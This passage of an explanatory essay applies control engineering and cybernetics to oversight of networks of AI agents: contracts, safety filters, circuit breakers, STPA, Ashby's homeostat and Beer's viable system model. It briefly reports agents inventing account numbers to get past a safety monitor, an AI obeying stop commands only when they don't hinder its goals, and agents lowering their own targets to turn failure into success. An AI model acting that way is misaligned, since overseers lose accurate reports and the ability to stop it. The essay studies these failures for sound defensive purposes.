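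Bainbridge warned against artificially raising a computer's failure rate to keep people alert, because they would stop trusting the computer. The retailer could reduce this risk by telling the approver afterwards which errors were planted. A harder problem is that planted errors measure only how well people detect the kinds of error someone thought to plant, as *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* points out. An AI system that introduced errors deliberately could choose other kinds. Planted errors also would not reveal a loss like the one on garden chairs.

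Employers can also watch for warning signs, such as reviews that get shorter while the approval rate stays the same. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that this is workplace surveillance and that people may adjust their behaviour to the measure. For example, an approver who knows that review time is tracked can wait before clicking.

Another option is to change the interface so that reviewers record their own decision before seeing the AI's, or answer a question about what would change their mind. This can reduce the AI's influence on that decision, but it did not stop Glickman and Sharot's participants from absorbing bias over time. Mitchell and colleagues cite early evidence that people may dislike designs that reduce overreliance, so a company that wants satisfied users has a reason to avoid them. Their paper collects such remedies from research on other kinds of automation and adds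 some new ones, but doesn't test them on people who oversee agents.

The most promising change may be to ask people fewer and better questions. The same Claude Code users who approve 97% of permission prompts reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents. They may disagree with plans more often, but they are clearly not approving everything by reflex. A joint plan for the retailer's three agents would also let one approver see their combined effect on a sale in advance. Someone would still have to check that the agents followed the plan, because developers who oversee coding agents tend to treat a plan as a reliable guide to what the agent will do.

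## Control-engineering methods for keeping a network stable

To keep a network stable, control engineers usually restrict how components can affect one another, so that checks on individual components can support conclusions about the whole, or install devices that act automatically. They seldom rely on a person's attention. Most of these methods are older than language models, and some suit AI components much better than others.

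### Contracts between components

An *assume-guarantee contract* specifies what a component must do (the guarantee) and the conditions under which it must do it (the assumptions). In an example from *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (2026), an agent must keep refunds within the authorised limit if a policy service provides valid authorisation information. The agent violates the contract only if it exceeds the limit when the service has provided valid information.

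Contracts could have prevented the retailer's loss on garden chairs. The discount, rush order and courier could cost up to £18 a chair, and the usual profit was £15. Suppose the pricing agent guarantees at most 100 orders a day, by ending discounts at 95 and taking the chair off sale at 100. The delivery agent guarantees not to use couriers, on the assumption that there are at most 100 orders a day. The discount and rush order now cost at most £13 a chair, so every chair earns at least £2. Each approver can check one agent against one contract. Someone still has to add up the costs and confirm that the pricing agent's guarantee covers the delivery agent's assumption. But that person doesn't need to know how either agent works, and the result still holds if the retailer replaces an agent with another that satisfies the same contract.

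This reasoning is sound when influence runs in one direction. Belamfedel Alaoui and Saoud (2024) prove this in *Contract-Based Design for Hybrid Dynamical Systems and Invariance Properties* for chains of systems that combine gradual change with sudden jumps. They also show that the reasoning can fail in a feedback loop.

For example, suppose the pricing agent guarantees at most 100 orders only if deliveries are punctual, because it offers deep discounts after late deliveries to win back customers. The delivery agent guarantees punctual deliveries only if there are at most 100 orders. If the first day brings 150 orders and late deliveries, neither agent has violated its contract, because each guarantee applies only if the other is met.

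Feedback loops need a stronger kind of contract, in which the guarantee lasts slightly longer than the assumption. For example, the contract could require the pricing agent to limit today's orders to 100 if deliveries were punctual *up to yesterday*. On the first day there are no earlier deliveries, so the agent must keep orders within the limit, and the vans are punctual. The agent must then keep to the limit on the second day, and so on. *Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses circular contracts for groups of learning agents, in which each agent may rely on all the others meeting their obligations.

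It is hard to write the right contract for an AI agent and to prove that the agent satisfies it. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviews 38 studies on specifying, checking and enforcing safe behaviour. On one benchmark, only 25% to 34% of language models' translations from ordinary language into a formal planning language had the right meaning. An agent that satisfies a mistranslated contract can still do harm.

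*Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) combines guarantees for separate modules of tools and relies on isolation to extend those guarantees to any agent that uses the tools. This method doesn't require proving anything about the language model itself. The retailer's agents would be hard to isolate because they all act on the same customers, and the paper leaves shared resources to more general methods.

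Assumptions can also become false after someone has approved a contract, as when the supplier raised its price by £4. *Assured AI-Native Network Control Loops* (Belter and Głąbowski, 2026) discusses this problem in telecommunications, where one controller may increase data speeds while another saves energy on the same equipment. The paper proposes recording the assumptions behind each automated decision and watching for changes that invalidate them. This seems a sensible addition to contracts, but the paper offers only an initial architecture and model.

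### Passivity

Contracts can restrict any kind of behaviour, whereas *passivity* restricts only a component's ability to generate energy. A passive component, such as a spring, can't release more energy than it has stored and received. If engineers connect passive components in a way that doesn't add energy either, their total energy can't grow.

The energy doesn't have to be physical. It can be any stored quantity *S* that is never negative and satisfies

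*S*′ ≤ *u*·*y*

where *u* is the component's input and *y* its output. Each of the retailer's agents in the earlier model has the form *x*′ = −*x* + *u*, with *x* as its output. If *S* is *x*²/2, then *S*′ = −*x*² + *u*·*x*, which is never more than *u*·*x*. Both agents are therefore passive.

In one version of that model, the purchasing agent cuts its orders when discounts deepen. The pricing agent's input is *k*·*x*₂ and the purchasing agent's is −*k*·*x*₁, so the total energy changes at the rate

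−*x*₁² − *x*₂² + *k*·*x*₁·*x*₂ − *k*·*x*₁·*x*₂ = −*x*₁² − *x*₂²

The terms with *k* cancel, and the energy falls until both deviations are zero. This proves that the pair is stable for every *k*, even where the small-gain theorem is inconclusive. In the runaway version, the agents push each other upwards, so the same terms add to 2*k*·*x*₁·*x*₂, and the energy can grow once *k* exceeds one.

The agents pass the same component test in both versions, so the test is useful only together with a rule about how the agents connect. But the rule is easier to apply than a limit on gains, because nobody has to measure *k*. An engineer can connect more passive components to a network in the same way without recalculating everything.

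The method fails if information arrives late, because a delay can act like a source of energy. The loop in which an overseer corrected excess stock is passive without a delay, but its swings grew when the reports were an hour old. A more basic problem is that nobody has an energy function for a language model. A purchasing agent that usually cuts orders during a sale might one day mistake the extra sales for lasting demand and order more, which would reverse the sign the proof depends on. Passivity is therefore better suited to the simple controllers that a language model might supervise than to the model itself.

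### A slow language model above a fast controller

In *Large Language Models in the Loop*, Du and Chan (2026) survey designs that separate these two roles. In the arrangement they favour, a conventional controller corrects the system every few milliseconds, and engineers prove in advance that it is stable. The language model acts as a slow supervisor that can change the controller's settings, such as a target or a limit, every few seconds or minutes. The controller keeps the latest settings until new ones arrive.

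Part of the appeal is that engineers already know how to analyse many of the resulting problems. A slow answer from the model is a delay, and a failed call is like a lost message. A hallucination is different, because the controller receives a plausible setting and acts on it. Du and Chan treat it as a disturbance by writing the model's setting as

*θ* = *θ*\* + *δ*

where *θ*\* is the ideal setting and *δ* is the error. They assume a limit on how often large errors occur:

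*P*(|*δ*| > *ε*) ≤ *β*(*ε*)

This means the probability of an error larger than *ε* is at most *β*(*ε*). They also assume that an error in the setting changes the controller's output by at most a fixed multiple of that error.

Their stability template combines these assumptions. If the controller is input-to-state stable with ideal settings, the system with the language model should stay within some distance of its goal. That distance grows as the model's errors get larger and the time between its updates gets longer.

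Suppose a simple controller moves the retailer's stock *x* towards a target *θ* according to *x*′ = −(*x* − *θ*). If the right target is 100 chairs but the model sets it to 110, stock settles at 110. The retailer pays to store ten extra chairs, but the stock doesn't grow without limit.

Du and Chan call their result "a design template, not a theorem", which engineers would have to turn into a proof for each real system under that system's assumptions. They report that such proofs are almost entirely missing from the research they surveyed. The main obstacle is the assumption about errors. A language model can assign a high probability to a wrong answer, so engineers can't work out *β* from these probabilities.

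Even with a valid *β*, large errors might be frequent. If 1% of errors exceed ten chairs and the model updates the target every minute, errors that large occur about 14 times a day. The controller could instead reject any target outside the range 80 to 120. If the ideal target is 100, stock would then settle within 20 chairs of it, whatever the model's output. This guarantee is stronger because it doesn't depend on the model's accuracy, but somebody has to choose the range and update it when demand changes.

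Du and Chan's framework also lets the model adjust how strongly the controller responds. The effect of an error in that setting grows with the deviation, so it can't be treated as a disturbance of limited size. If stock reports are half an hour old, for example, correcting at a rate of more than about 3.1 times the deviation per hour makes the swings grow. Engineers would need to restrict the model to strengths they had proved safe. Even then, switching rapidly between two safe strengths can make some systems unstable.

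Du and Chan find that stability analysis is scarcest for systems in which language models coordinate many machines, such as drones, cooperating vehicles and traffic signals. In these networks a model can change each machine's target and which machines influence one another, so a stable controller for every machine isn't enough to keep the network stable.

### Safety filters

A safety filter sits between the component that proposes an action and the equipment that carries it out. It passes safe commands unchanged and alters the others as little as possible. A *control barrier function* provides a precise rule for this. Engineers choose a function *h*(*x*) that is zero or positive whenever the system is safe, and allow only commands for which

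*h*′ ≥ −*α*·*h*

where *α* is a positive number. The system may approach the edge of the safe range, but more and more slowly, and at the edge it can't go any further.

Suppose the warehouse holds 100 chairs. Let *x* be the current stock and *u* the number of chairs arriving per hour minus the number leaving, so that *x*′ = *u*. The remaining space, *h* = 100 − *x*, is the barrier function. Since *h*′ = −*u*, the rule becomes

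*u* ≤ *α*·(100 − *x*)

With *α* at 0.5 per hour, the filter treats a purchasing agent that always wants 12 more chairs an hour as follows.

| Chairs in stock | Highest rate the rule allows | Rate after filtering |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 20 per hour | 12 per hour |
| 80 | 10 per hour | 10 per hour |
| 90 | 5 per hour | 5 per hour |
| 100 | 0 per hour | 0 per hour |

An agent that demanded 30 chairs an hour from a starting stock of 60 would reach about 85 after two hours and would never exceed 100. The proof doesn't depend on how the agent chose its demand, so it holds whether the demand came from a good forecast or a hallucination. This makes filters unusually suitable for AI components. Du and Chan cite SwarmGPT, a system in which a language model proposes waypoints for a choreographed drone swarm and an optimisation program corrects them. They consider a language model with a certified filter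 the only approach that offers a real safety guarantee for networks of this kind today.

The guarantee depends on the equation for *x* being correct. If customers return three chairs an hour and the filter doesn't count them, the rule lets stock settle at 106, provided the retailer can send chairs away once the warehouse is over its limit. If it can't, stock keeps rising. No one has a function *h* for requirements such as treating customers fairly, either.

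In a network, filters can also contradict each other. When the warehouse is full, its filter requires chairs to leave as fast as they arrive, while a filter on the vans may forbid another load. Both filters are correct, but no command satisfies both, so engineers have to design them together.

A filter also doesn't ensure that a system completes its tasks. Dantas and colleagues describe a study of agents that carry out transactions for users, in which a monitor blocked up to 94% of unsafe actions. In most settings, the agents still completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly. They invented account numbers and other identifiers to get past the checks, and became stuck when the monitor blocked those too. The study used only two openly available models and nobody has replicated its exact figures, so Dantas and colleagues give the finding their lowest certainty rating. Still, a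 network that is safe only when it does nothing useful isn't under control in the sense of reaching its goal.

### Damping, rate limits and circuit breakers

Engineers can slow or interrupt a disturbance even when they can't describe the safe range of every component. *Damping* opposes a deviation, much as a shock absorber stops a car from bouncing. An example is the extra correction that each approver could add to the retailer's runaway pair. To choose the strength of the damping, engineers need an upper limit for *k*, which for language-model agents would usually be an estimate from tests.

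A *rate limit* restricts how quickly an output can change. It requires much less knowledge than damping but guarantees less. In the runaway pair, an initial deviation of one unit would grow to about 22,000 units after ten units of time if the equations still applied. If no output can change by more than one unit per unit of time, the deviation reaches at most 11 units in that time. The limit gives people time to react but doesn't return the pair to normal.

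Rate limits also slow corrections. If the purchasing agent may change stock by only five chairs a day, it needs 20 days to clear an excess of 100. In a feedback loop, this lag can make swings worse. The problem is well known in aircraft, where pilots can start to over-correct when the control surfaces can't move as fast as commanded. An organisation also has to limit the combined changes its AI agents make, because twenty agents that each stay within their own limit can still change a market quickly together.

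A *circuit breaker* stops an activity when a measurement crosses a threshold. US stock exchanges introduced market-wide trading halts after the crash of October 1987. Under the current rules, trading generally pauses for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7% in a day and again if the fall reaches 13%, and it stops for the day at 20%. The halt is meant to give traders time to check their information and find buyers.

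The flash crash of 6 May 2010 provides some evidence that trading halts work. An automatic mechanism paused trading in E-mini futures for five seconds, and when trading resumed their price steadied and began to recover, but many individual shares continued to fall. In March 2020 the halt triggered by a 7% fall took effect on four days, and the fall didn't reach 13% on any of them. Nobody can know how far prices would have fallen without the halts.

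The best-known evidence against trading halts comes from China. In January 2016, it introduced a rule that halted trading for 15 minutes when the market fell 5% and closed the market for the day when it fell 7%. The market hit both thresholds on the first trading day and again three days later, when it closed less than half an hour after opening. The regulator then suspended the rule. A likely explanation is the *magnet effect*, in which traders sell early because they fear that a halt will trap them. The economist Avanidhar Subrahmanyam described this possibility in a theoretical model in 1994. The Chinese thresholds were close together, which probably made the problem worse, so the episode is stronger evidence against that design than against halts in general.

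Giving each component its own circuit breaker can create another problem. On 24 August 2015, US exchanges halted trading in individual shares and exchange-traded funds nearly 1,300 times. An exchange-traded fund holds a collection of shares, and traders normally keep the fund's price close to the combined value of those shares. They couldn't easily do this while trading in some of the shares was halted.

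The retailer would face both problems. A purchasing agent that could predict a freeze on orders might order more beforehand. And if the breaker stopped only that agent, the pricing agent would keep selling chairs that nobody was restocking. A useful breaker has to stop the right group of components and leave them in a state where they can safely remain.

### Finding unsafe control actions with STPA

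All these methods require someone to know what could go wrong. *System-Theoretic Process Analysis* (STPA) is a way of finding out. Its developer, Nancy Leveson, treats safety as a problem of control, so that an accident can result from the interaction of components that all work properly. In *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025) describe four steps:

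1. Identify the losses to prevent, and the hazards, which are states of the system that could lead to them.
2. Draw the control structure, including who can act on what and what information returns to them.
3. Work out how each control action could be unsafe.
4. Find the scenarios that could cause each unsafe action.

At the retailer, the loss might be an unprofitable month, and the hazard might be selling chairs below cost. Ending a discount is one control action, and it can be unsafe in four ways.

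| Type of unsafe action | Ending a discount at the retailer |
|---|---|
| Nobody takes it when necessary | Orders exceed 100 a day and the discount continues |
| Someone takes it when unnecessary | The discount ends while the warehouse is too full |
| It happens at the wrong time | The discount ends an hour after the vans are full |
| It lasts for the wrong length of time | The discount returns before the backlog has cleared |

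In the fourth step, the retailer would look for reasons the discount might continue above 100 orders. The drawing would show that no information about the vans reaches the pricing approver. The retailer could find this gap before losing any money and without writing an equation, which makes STPA practical for language-model agents.

Barrett and colleagues adapt the method to loss of control of AI by linking the properties of AI systems to the ways a control loop can fail. For example, an AI system may process information much faster than the people controlling it, so their commands arrive too late. Or it may obey a stop command only when stopping doesn't interfere with its goals. Their worked example is an intelligence agency that uses AI agents to monitor chat messages.

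The study deliberately starts with a simple arrangement, in which people control a process that contains AI. It excludes systems with no single controller and interactions between several AI agents, so it does not yet cover the networks where component oversight is weakest. This limit comes more from the study than from STPA, whose drawings can include many controllers. The study also doesn't compare STPA with other methods, and it acknowledges that no hazard analysis can guarantee to find every hazard. The list of requirements that STPA produces is only as complete as the drawing, which becomes out of date if, for example, the purchasing agent starts sending messages directly to a competitor's agent.

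### The Iberian blackout of 28 April 2025

Electricity grids use most of these methods at once. At 12:33 on 28 April 2025, continental Spain and Portugal lost power in Europe's most severe blackout for more than 20 years. ENTSO-E, the association of European transmission system operators, published the findings of a 49-member expert panel (ENTSO-E, 2026). The blackout involved conventional grid equipment, not AI, but it tests what control of a whole network can achieve because Spain had a system operator responsible for its whole grid.

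The blackout was the first in Europe caused by excessive voltage. Lightly loaded power lines tend to raise the voltage. Coils called shunt reactors lower it by absorbing *reactive power*, energy that flows back and forth without doing useful work. Generators can also absorb reactive power.

The grid went through two periods of oscillation in the half hour before the blackout. According to the official reports, as summarised by Bialek (2026) in *The 2025 Iberian Blackout*, the operators reconnected power lines, reduced exports to France and disconnected some reactors, among other measures. These steps followed a protocol that the French and Spanish operators shared, and they damped the oscillations. The steps also raised the voltage, though it remained within its operating range, according to ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026).

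The later sequence was much faster:

- At 12:32:57, generators near Granada with an output of 355 megawatts disconnected.
- At 12:33:16, another 727 megawatts disconnected in Badajoz.
- One second later, a further 928 megawatts disconnected in several provinces.
- By 12:33:21, the alternating-current lines to France and Morocco had disconnected.

Each loss of generation removed equipment that had been absorbing reactive power and left some lines more lightly loaded. Both effects raised the voltage, which caused more generators to disconnect. The first three losses happened within about 20 seconds.

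Disconnecting a generator at high voltage protects that generator, but here the disconnections made conditions worse for the others. This only partly resembles the failures in which every component works as intended, because the panel found that many protection settings differed from the applicable requirements or did not suit the system's needs. Some conventional generators also did not provide the voltage control that the rules required. In the language of contracts, some components did not meet their guarantees, and some of the guarantees were too weak. For example, renewable generators operated with a fixed ratio of reactive to useful power, so they did not respond to changes in voltage.

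The remaining defences were too slow or did not address the excessive voltage. At 12:32, only about 58% of Spain's shunt reactor capacity was in use, and staff could not connect the rest by hand in time. Some generators had no limit on how quickly they could change their output, so they could affect the voltage as abruptly as switching equipment on or off. Automatic load shedding then disconnected customers, which normally helps when there is too little generation but could not stop a blackout caused by excessive voltage. Bialek explains that it raised the voltage further by reducing the load on the lines, but adds that the investigation found the blackout would have happened even without it.

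Separation did work at the lines to France, which disconnected and stopped the disturbance from spreading. The rest of Europe's grid experienced no significant disruption.

The investigation identified many interacting factors and doesn't support a simple explanation such as too much renewable energy. It did not assign liability. UKERC's *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* (2026) quotes its conclusion that significantly more inertia, the tendency of heavy rotating generators to resist changes in frequency, would not have kept Spain and Portugal synchronised with the rest of Europe.

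The blackout is good evidence that assigning someone to the whole network isn't enough, even if that person has authority, measurements and a tested procedure. The operators' procedure controlled the oscillations but left less room for a rise in voltage. The panel's recommendations cover oscillations, voltage rises and protection settings, and call for defence plans that can deal with rapid changes in voltage. ENTSO-E says the necessary technology already exists.

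## Cybernetic designs for self-regulating networks

The protection devices on the Iberian grid acted automatically, but they could only apply the settings their owners had chosen, even when those settings made the blackout worse. Cybernetics offers designs in which a network also changes its own settings when they stop working. *Self-regulation* is a network's ability to correct its own deviations without a person deciding each correction.

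In a self-regulating design, people decide in advance which quantities must stay within which limits, and the network finds the corrections needed to keep them there. If the retailer instead hired someone to approve joint plans for its three agents, that person would still have to judge every plan.

### Ashby's homeostat

Ashby built a machine of this kind, the homeostat, in the late 1940s. It had four units, each with a magnet on a pivot. The further a magnet swung from its center, the more current its unit sent to the other three, which pushed their magnets one way or the other. The four magnet positions were the machine's *essential variables*, the quantities that have to stay within limits, like body temperature in an animal.

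With some connections, the magnets returned to the centre after a push. With others they ran away, as the retailer's discounts and stock did at *k* = 2. Ashby let four stepping switches choose some of the connections. Each switch had 25 positions with random values, so there were 390,625 combinations. The machine then worked as follows:

1. A disturbance moves a magnet, and the currents between the units push all four magnets. If the connections are good, the magnets return to the centre.
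2. If the connections are bad, a magnet swings out to about 45 degrees and closes a relay.
3. The relay moves that unit's switch to its next position, which gives the unit new random connections.
4. The machine runs with these connections for two or three seconds. If the magnet is still too far out, the switch moves again.
5. Once all four magnets stay within their limits, the switches stop and the machine keeps its current connections.

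The first step is the inner loop, and the others form the outer loop. Ashby called a system with both loops *ultrastable*. In a lecture on the homeostat, Di Paolo (2006) describes an ultrastable system as an ordinary regulator that handles one type of disturbance and can reorganise itself to cope with a second. *A Mobile Homeostat with Three Degrees of Freedom* describes the reorganisation as effectively producing a new machine.

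In one test, Ashby reversed a connection between two units by hand, which made them unstable. The first new switch position happened to stabilise them. When he repeated the test, they needed three changes of switch position. An ordinary autopilot with its controls connected backwards would make a roll worse until the plane crashed, whereas an ultrastable one, if it had enough time, would keep changing its connections until the plane levelled out.

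The retailer's runaway pair shows why random search is attractive. Suppose each agent reacts to the other with a strength of 2, but the direction of each reaction can change. The pair settles whenever the two reactions have opposite signs, so two of the four arrangements are stable. A random search would find a stable one in two tries on average, without anyone having to know *k*.

However, in one of the stable arrangements, the pricing agent cuts its discounts when the warehouse is too full. A homeostat would keep that arrangement as readily as the more sensible one, because it checks only whether the essential variables are within their limits.

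### How the search grows

Random search works for four units but not for many. Suppose each variable has an even chance of settling each second. If *N* variables are so tightly connected that all must settle in the same second, the search takes 2ᴺ seconds on average. If they can settle one after another and stay settled, it takes 2*N* seconds on average. If they are completely separate, they can all search at once, and the total time is the time the slowest one takes.

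| Variables | All in the same second | One after another | Separately |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 16 seconds | 8 seconds | About 4 seconds |
| 20 | 12 days | 40 seconds | About 6 seconds |
| 100 | 4 × 10²² years | 200 seconds | About 8 seconds |

In *Ashby's mobile homeostat*, Battle (2014) found a similar pattern in a simulated robot. The robot took longer to reach equilibrium with more units and less time with fewer connections between them.

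A large self-regulating network therefore has to consist of parts that can adapt mostly separately, much like Simon's nearly decomposable systems. Ashby's example was a learner driver who steers towards the pavement whenever they change gear, and who has to learn to make the two actions independent.

Ashby acknowledged other weaknesses. The homeostat reorganises only after a variable has exceeded its limits, so it can't avoid a state that is immediately fatal. It usually loses an old solution when it finds a new one. A short trial may end before a good arrangement has had time to work, while a long one prolongs the harm from a bad arrangement.

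The retailer could keep the two loops but replace the random search with a short list of tested changes, since no sensible business would let its agents try random prices on customers. Suppose it requires an average profit of at least £5 a chair. If profit falls below that, the network ends rush orders, and if that isn't enough, it ends discounts as well. For the chairs that lost £3 each, the first change would raise profit to £2 and the second to at least £10. People would choose the limit and the list, but nobody would have to diagnose the problem before the network responded. The network would still have to call someone if profit remained below the limit after every change on the list.

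### The five functions of a viable system

Stafford Beer applied Ashby's ideas to whole organisations. In *The Viable System Model*, Beer (1989) defines a viable system as one capable of independent existence, and argues that every such system needs five interacting functions, which he calls Systems One to Five. System Three includes an audit channel called *Three Star*.

| Function | What it does | Who does it at the retailer | What has gone wrong |
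|---|---|---|---|
| One: operations | Does the work | The three agents and their approvers | – |
| Two: coordination | Stops the operations from driving one another into swings | Nobody | Discounts and stock pushed each other upwards |
| Three: management of the whole | Divides resources and sets joint limits | Nobody | Three concessions added up to more than the £15 profit |
| Three Star: audit | Checks the operations directly from time to time | Nobody | The forecast of 60 chairs looked perfect when customers wanted 80 |
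| Four: looking ahead | Watches the outside world and plans for change | Nobody | The supplier's £4 price rise made the old limits unsafe |
| Five: identity and policy | Decides what the business is for | The owners | The agents' separate objectives took the place of profit |

The table separates problems that might otherwise all look like a lack of supervision. Coordination, for example, can be improved without adding another approver. If the purchasing agent left discounted sales out of its forecasts, a discount would no longer cause it to order too much, which would greatly weaken the loop between discounts and stock. An approver who checked each order more carefully would not change that loop.

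In *Diagnosing the System*, Beer (1985) warns that people are most likely to misinterpret Systems Two and Three Star. System Two deals only with oscillation, so a general rulebook doesn't count. System Three Star consists of sporadic, detailed checks on actual operations. A monthly profit report doesn't qualify because it is regular and contains little detail. A furniture retailer would do better to follow ten randomly chosen chairs from the supplier to the customer's door, and to ask some people why they left without buying anything.

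Beer also says that when System Four is missing, senior managers, who have usually been promoted from System Three, return to the daily problems they understand and stop thinking about the future. He compares the resulting organization to a cat without its higher brain, which reacts when someone prods it but cannot plan. At the retailer, the owner might spend the spring sale overriding individual prices.

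The five functions repeat at every level, because every viable system contains viable systems and belongs to a larger one. Beer calls this *recursion*. The retailer's delivery operation, for example, has vans that do the work, a timetable that keeps them out of one another's way and someone who divides the routes. The retailer may be one of many sellers on an online marketplace. Each level deals with most of its own disturbances, so the level above needs much less information. The pricing agent fits the scheme less well, because it could hardly exist independently. Beer's scheme is therefore easier to apply to teams of people and agents than to every piece of software.

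An alarm channel prevents this filtering from hiding an emergency. Beer called it *algedonic*, from the Greek words for pain and pleasure. Suppose a large firm has three layers of staff between its delivery agent and its owners, and each layer passes on 80% of serious problems, so the owners hear about only 51% of them. An algedonic alarm bypasses all three layers. At the retailer, it could alert the owners whenever the average chair sold at a loss for an hour. The alarm would have to be rare, because owners who received false alarms every day would probably start to ignore them.

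Beer also thought that the top of an organisation could be much more reliable than its members. In *Brain of the Firm*, he considers a boss, three senior managers and their staff, who all share information freely. Although each report has a 30% chance of being wrong, he calculates that each of the four leaders is right 76% of the time, and that the group is wrong only about 0.33% of the time (0.24⁴).

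This figure assumes that the leaders' errors are independent and that the group succeeds whenever at least one of them is right. If the four were AI models that always made the same mistakes, the group would be wrong 24% of the time. Even if their errors were independent, the leaders who were wrong would have to recognise the right answer.

### Chile's Project Cybersyn

The best-known attempt to put Beer's model into practice was in Chile. In 1971 Salvador Allende's government was nationalising much of the country's industry, and one of its officials, Fernando Flores, invited Beer to help manage the nationalised industries. The historian Eden Medina gives a full account in *Cybernetic Revolutionaries* (2011).

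Project Cybersyn had four parts. Telex machines, which sent typed messages by wire, linked factories to Santiago, the capital. Software checked production figures for unusual changes. A simulation of the economy was meant to let planners try out policies, and an operations room with seven chairs and several screens was meant to help officials discuss what they learned. Under the plan, a factory would have a set time to fix a problem before an alarm went to the next level up.

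In October 1972, truck owners went on strike, and many shopkeepers and professionals joined them. Officials used the telex machines to find out where goods were short, which roads were open and which trucks could still run. The network carried about 2,000 messages a day. According to a much-repeated account, it helped the government keep essential supplies moving with about 200 trucks while some 40,000 drivers were on strike.

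The strike is weak evidence for Beer's theory, although he calls Chile the most significant large-scale application of his approach. The help came from fast communication, which would have been useful under almost any theory of management. The operations room was still unfinished, and the software and simulation played little part. A few hundred trucks also could not replace a national fleet, so other factors must have mattered. The strike ended in early November, after Allende brought military officers into his cabinet.

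The military coup of September 1973 ended the project before anyone could test it for longer. By then only part of the nationalised industry had joined, and there was no comparable group of factories under a different system. The coup is not evidence against the model, since a method for managing factories could hardly have prevented it.

### Proposals for AI agents in 2026

Well before today's AI agents, Thompson (2011) used Beer's model in *Viable Computing Systems* to design computer systems that manage themselves. The online essay *The viable system model and multi scale agency* suggests the model could lead to a theory of how agents can form larger agents. Two papers from 2026 make more detailed proposals.

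Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Agent Use of Agent Beings*, argue that developers assemble agents by trial and error and that cybernetics could provide the missing theory. They turn six classical ideas, including feedback, requisite variety and ultrastability, into design principles. Some of their recommendations are quite specific:

- After a failed test, a coding agent must write down the cause before it edits the code again.
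- Every 20 to 50 steps, software reminds the agent of its original task and lists what is still broken. If the same faults remain after several checks, the agent must reconsider the goal or ask a person.
- An agent that types commands into a computer needs human approval for any destructive command, however confident it is.
- A simple program watches the agent's recent actions for signs that it is going round in circles.

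Wang and colleagues think the last kind of monitoring would be the most valuable improvement and require the fewest resources. This is a prediction, because their position paper contains no experiments. They call their recommendations falsifiable, and researchers could test the reminders, for example, by comparing agents that receive them with agents that don't.

They also change Ashby's outer loop, which alters the connections but not the limits, so that it revises the limits when an agent keeps violating them. This is useful if the original task was impossible, but it also lets an agent turn a failure into a success by lowering the standard. If the retailer's network could not earn £5 a chair, Ashby's version would keep searching for a better arrangement, while theirs might lower the target to £2. They suggest asking a person as one response, and their research agent needs explicit confirmation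 before it adopts a new question. That confirmation should probably be compulsory for a network that handles money.

Telukunta, Lilis and Baron (2026), in *The CASE Framework*, propose a scheme for companies with many agents. It uses control theory for single agents, the theory of complex adaptive systems for groups of agents, cybernetics for teams of people and agents, and reliability engineering for the whole fleet. It includes Beer's alarm channel, in the form of alerts that go straight to an accountable executive. It also adapts recursion by giving each team full oversight of its own agents within company-wide limits. The central condition for human oversight is

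*V*(people) × *G* ≥ *V*(agents)

where *V* is variety and *G* is the factor by which tools such as automatic sorting and summaries multiply what people can handle. The condition must hold at the busiest time. If an approver can deal with 60 kinds of situation and the agents produce 600, *G* has to be at least 10. Telukunta and colleagues would block any deployment that fails this test. They add that easier deployment makes the test harder to pass. Ten agents can form 45 pairs, for example, but 20 can form 190.

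They argue for these mechanisms from theory and their own experience of running such systems, but do not test whether any mechanism prevents failures. Their three studies examine public records. In the first, AI models classified 62 incidents by which of the four layers had failed, and an author settled disagreements. Interactions between agents played a part in 27% of incidents, and 82% involved more than one layer. In the second, none of 22 software tools fully covered interactions between agents. In the third, none of 35 company deployments showed public evidence of any safeguard at that layer.

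Two of their predictions failed. They expected a substantial share of incidents to start with groups of agents or with human supervision, but only 15% did. They also expected human supervision to be the weakest layer in companies, but the weakest layer was the interactions between agents.

Telukunta and colleagues assigned each incident to the earliest layer that could have stopped it, and in 84% of cases that was the individual agent. Good component controls could therefore have prevented most of the recorded incidents. The 84% figure probably overstates how much these controls could achieve in large networks, because few companies run such networks yet and failures there may be harder to notice. The 82% figure has the opposite problem, because any incident that becomes public has also got past whatever monitoring and supervision existed, so a classifier can often find a second layer to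 blame.

The classifications are also only moderately reliable. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, agreement was 0.83 between two prompts to the same model, but only 0.64 with a model from another company. The study of companies counted a safeguard as missing when there was no public evidence of it, although firms may not publish everything they do.

### Can anyone measure variety or refute the model?

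The condition for human oversight is less exact than it looks, because variety depends on what someone chooses to count. Beer's easy case is a factory that can make eight products in eight colours on eight machines, which gives 512 possibilities, or 9 bits. The retailer's three concessions have 324 combinations in whole pounds, or about 8.3 bits. In pence they have about 201 million, or 27.6 bits, although the business is the same. A language model that can write any message to a supplier has no natural list of actions to count.

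Telukunta and colleagues concede that variety of this kind is hard to estimate precisely, but think it can be approximated from records of agents' behaviour. The approximation may be good enough to compare one month with the next, if the counting method stays the same. It is a poor basis for blocking deployments, because a team could pass the test by counting in pounds instead of pence.

Beer answers critics who call requisite variety a truism by asking why managers so often act as if it were false. This is a good reason to ask whether an overseer has enough responses. Without a numerical measure, an organisation could still list last year's ten worst incidents and check which of them the overseer could have recognised and stopped.

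A more serious objection to Beer's model is that it can fit any organisation after the fact. An analyst can attribute a business's failure to a missing function, or, if the business survives without an obvious System Two, find one in the staff's lunchtime conversations. Beer accepts that the model has no "correct" interpretation, only more or less useful ones, and that its boundaries and even the number five are arbitrary. The retailer's table has the same weakness, because we knew what had gone wrong before we filled it in. Berrisford, in *Beer’s ideas*, questions more generally whether terms from the hard sciences apply in softer ones.

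Beer replies that nobody can prove a model but people can try to falsify it, and that his has held up in many applications. He says his confidence comes largely from how quickly an experienced user can find an organisation's problems. That isn't a strong test, since most organisations have several problems and an experienced consultant might find them with any checklist. In a better test, analysts working separately would record which functions were missing in 50 businesses, and then compare how those businesses did over the next five years. The analysts would have to agree with one another reasonably often.

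A more modest defence is that the model doesn't need to be a scientific law. According to O'Reilly's *The Viable Systems Model*, Beer described it as an "insight machine" rather than a technocratic solution. On that view, the table is useful if it prompts the retailer to ask who coordinates the agents and who audits them. This is reasonable, but it doesn't guarantee that a network with all five functions is under control.

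### Who sets the limits

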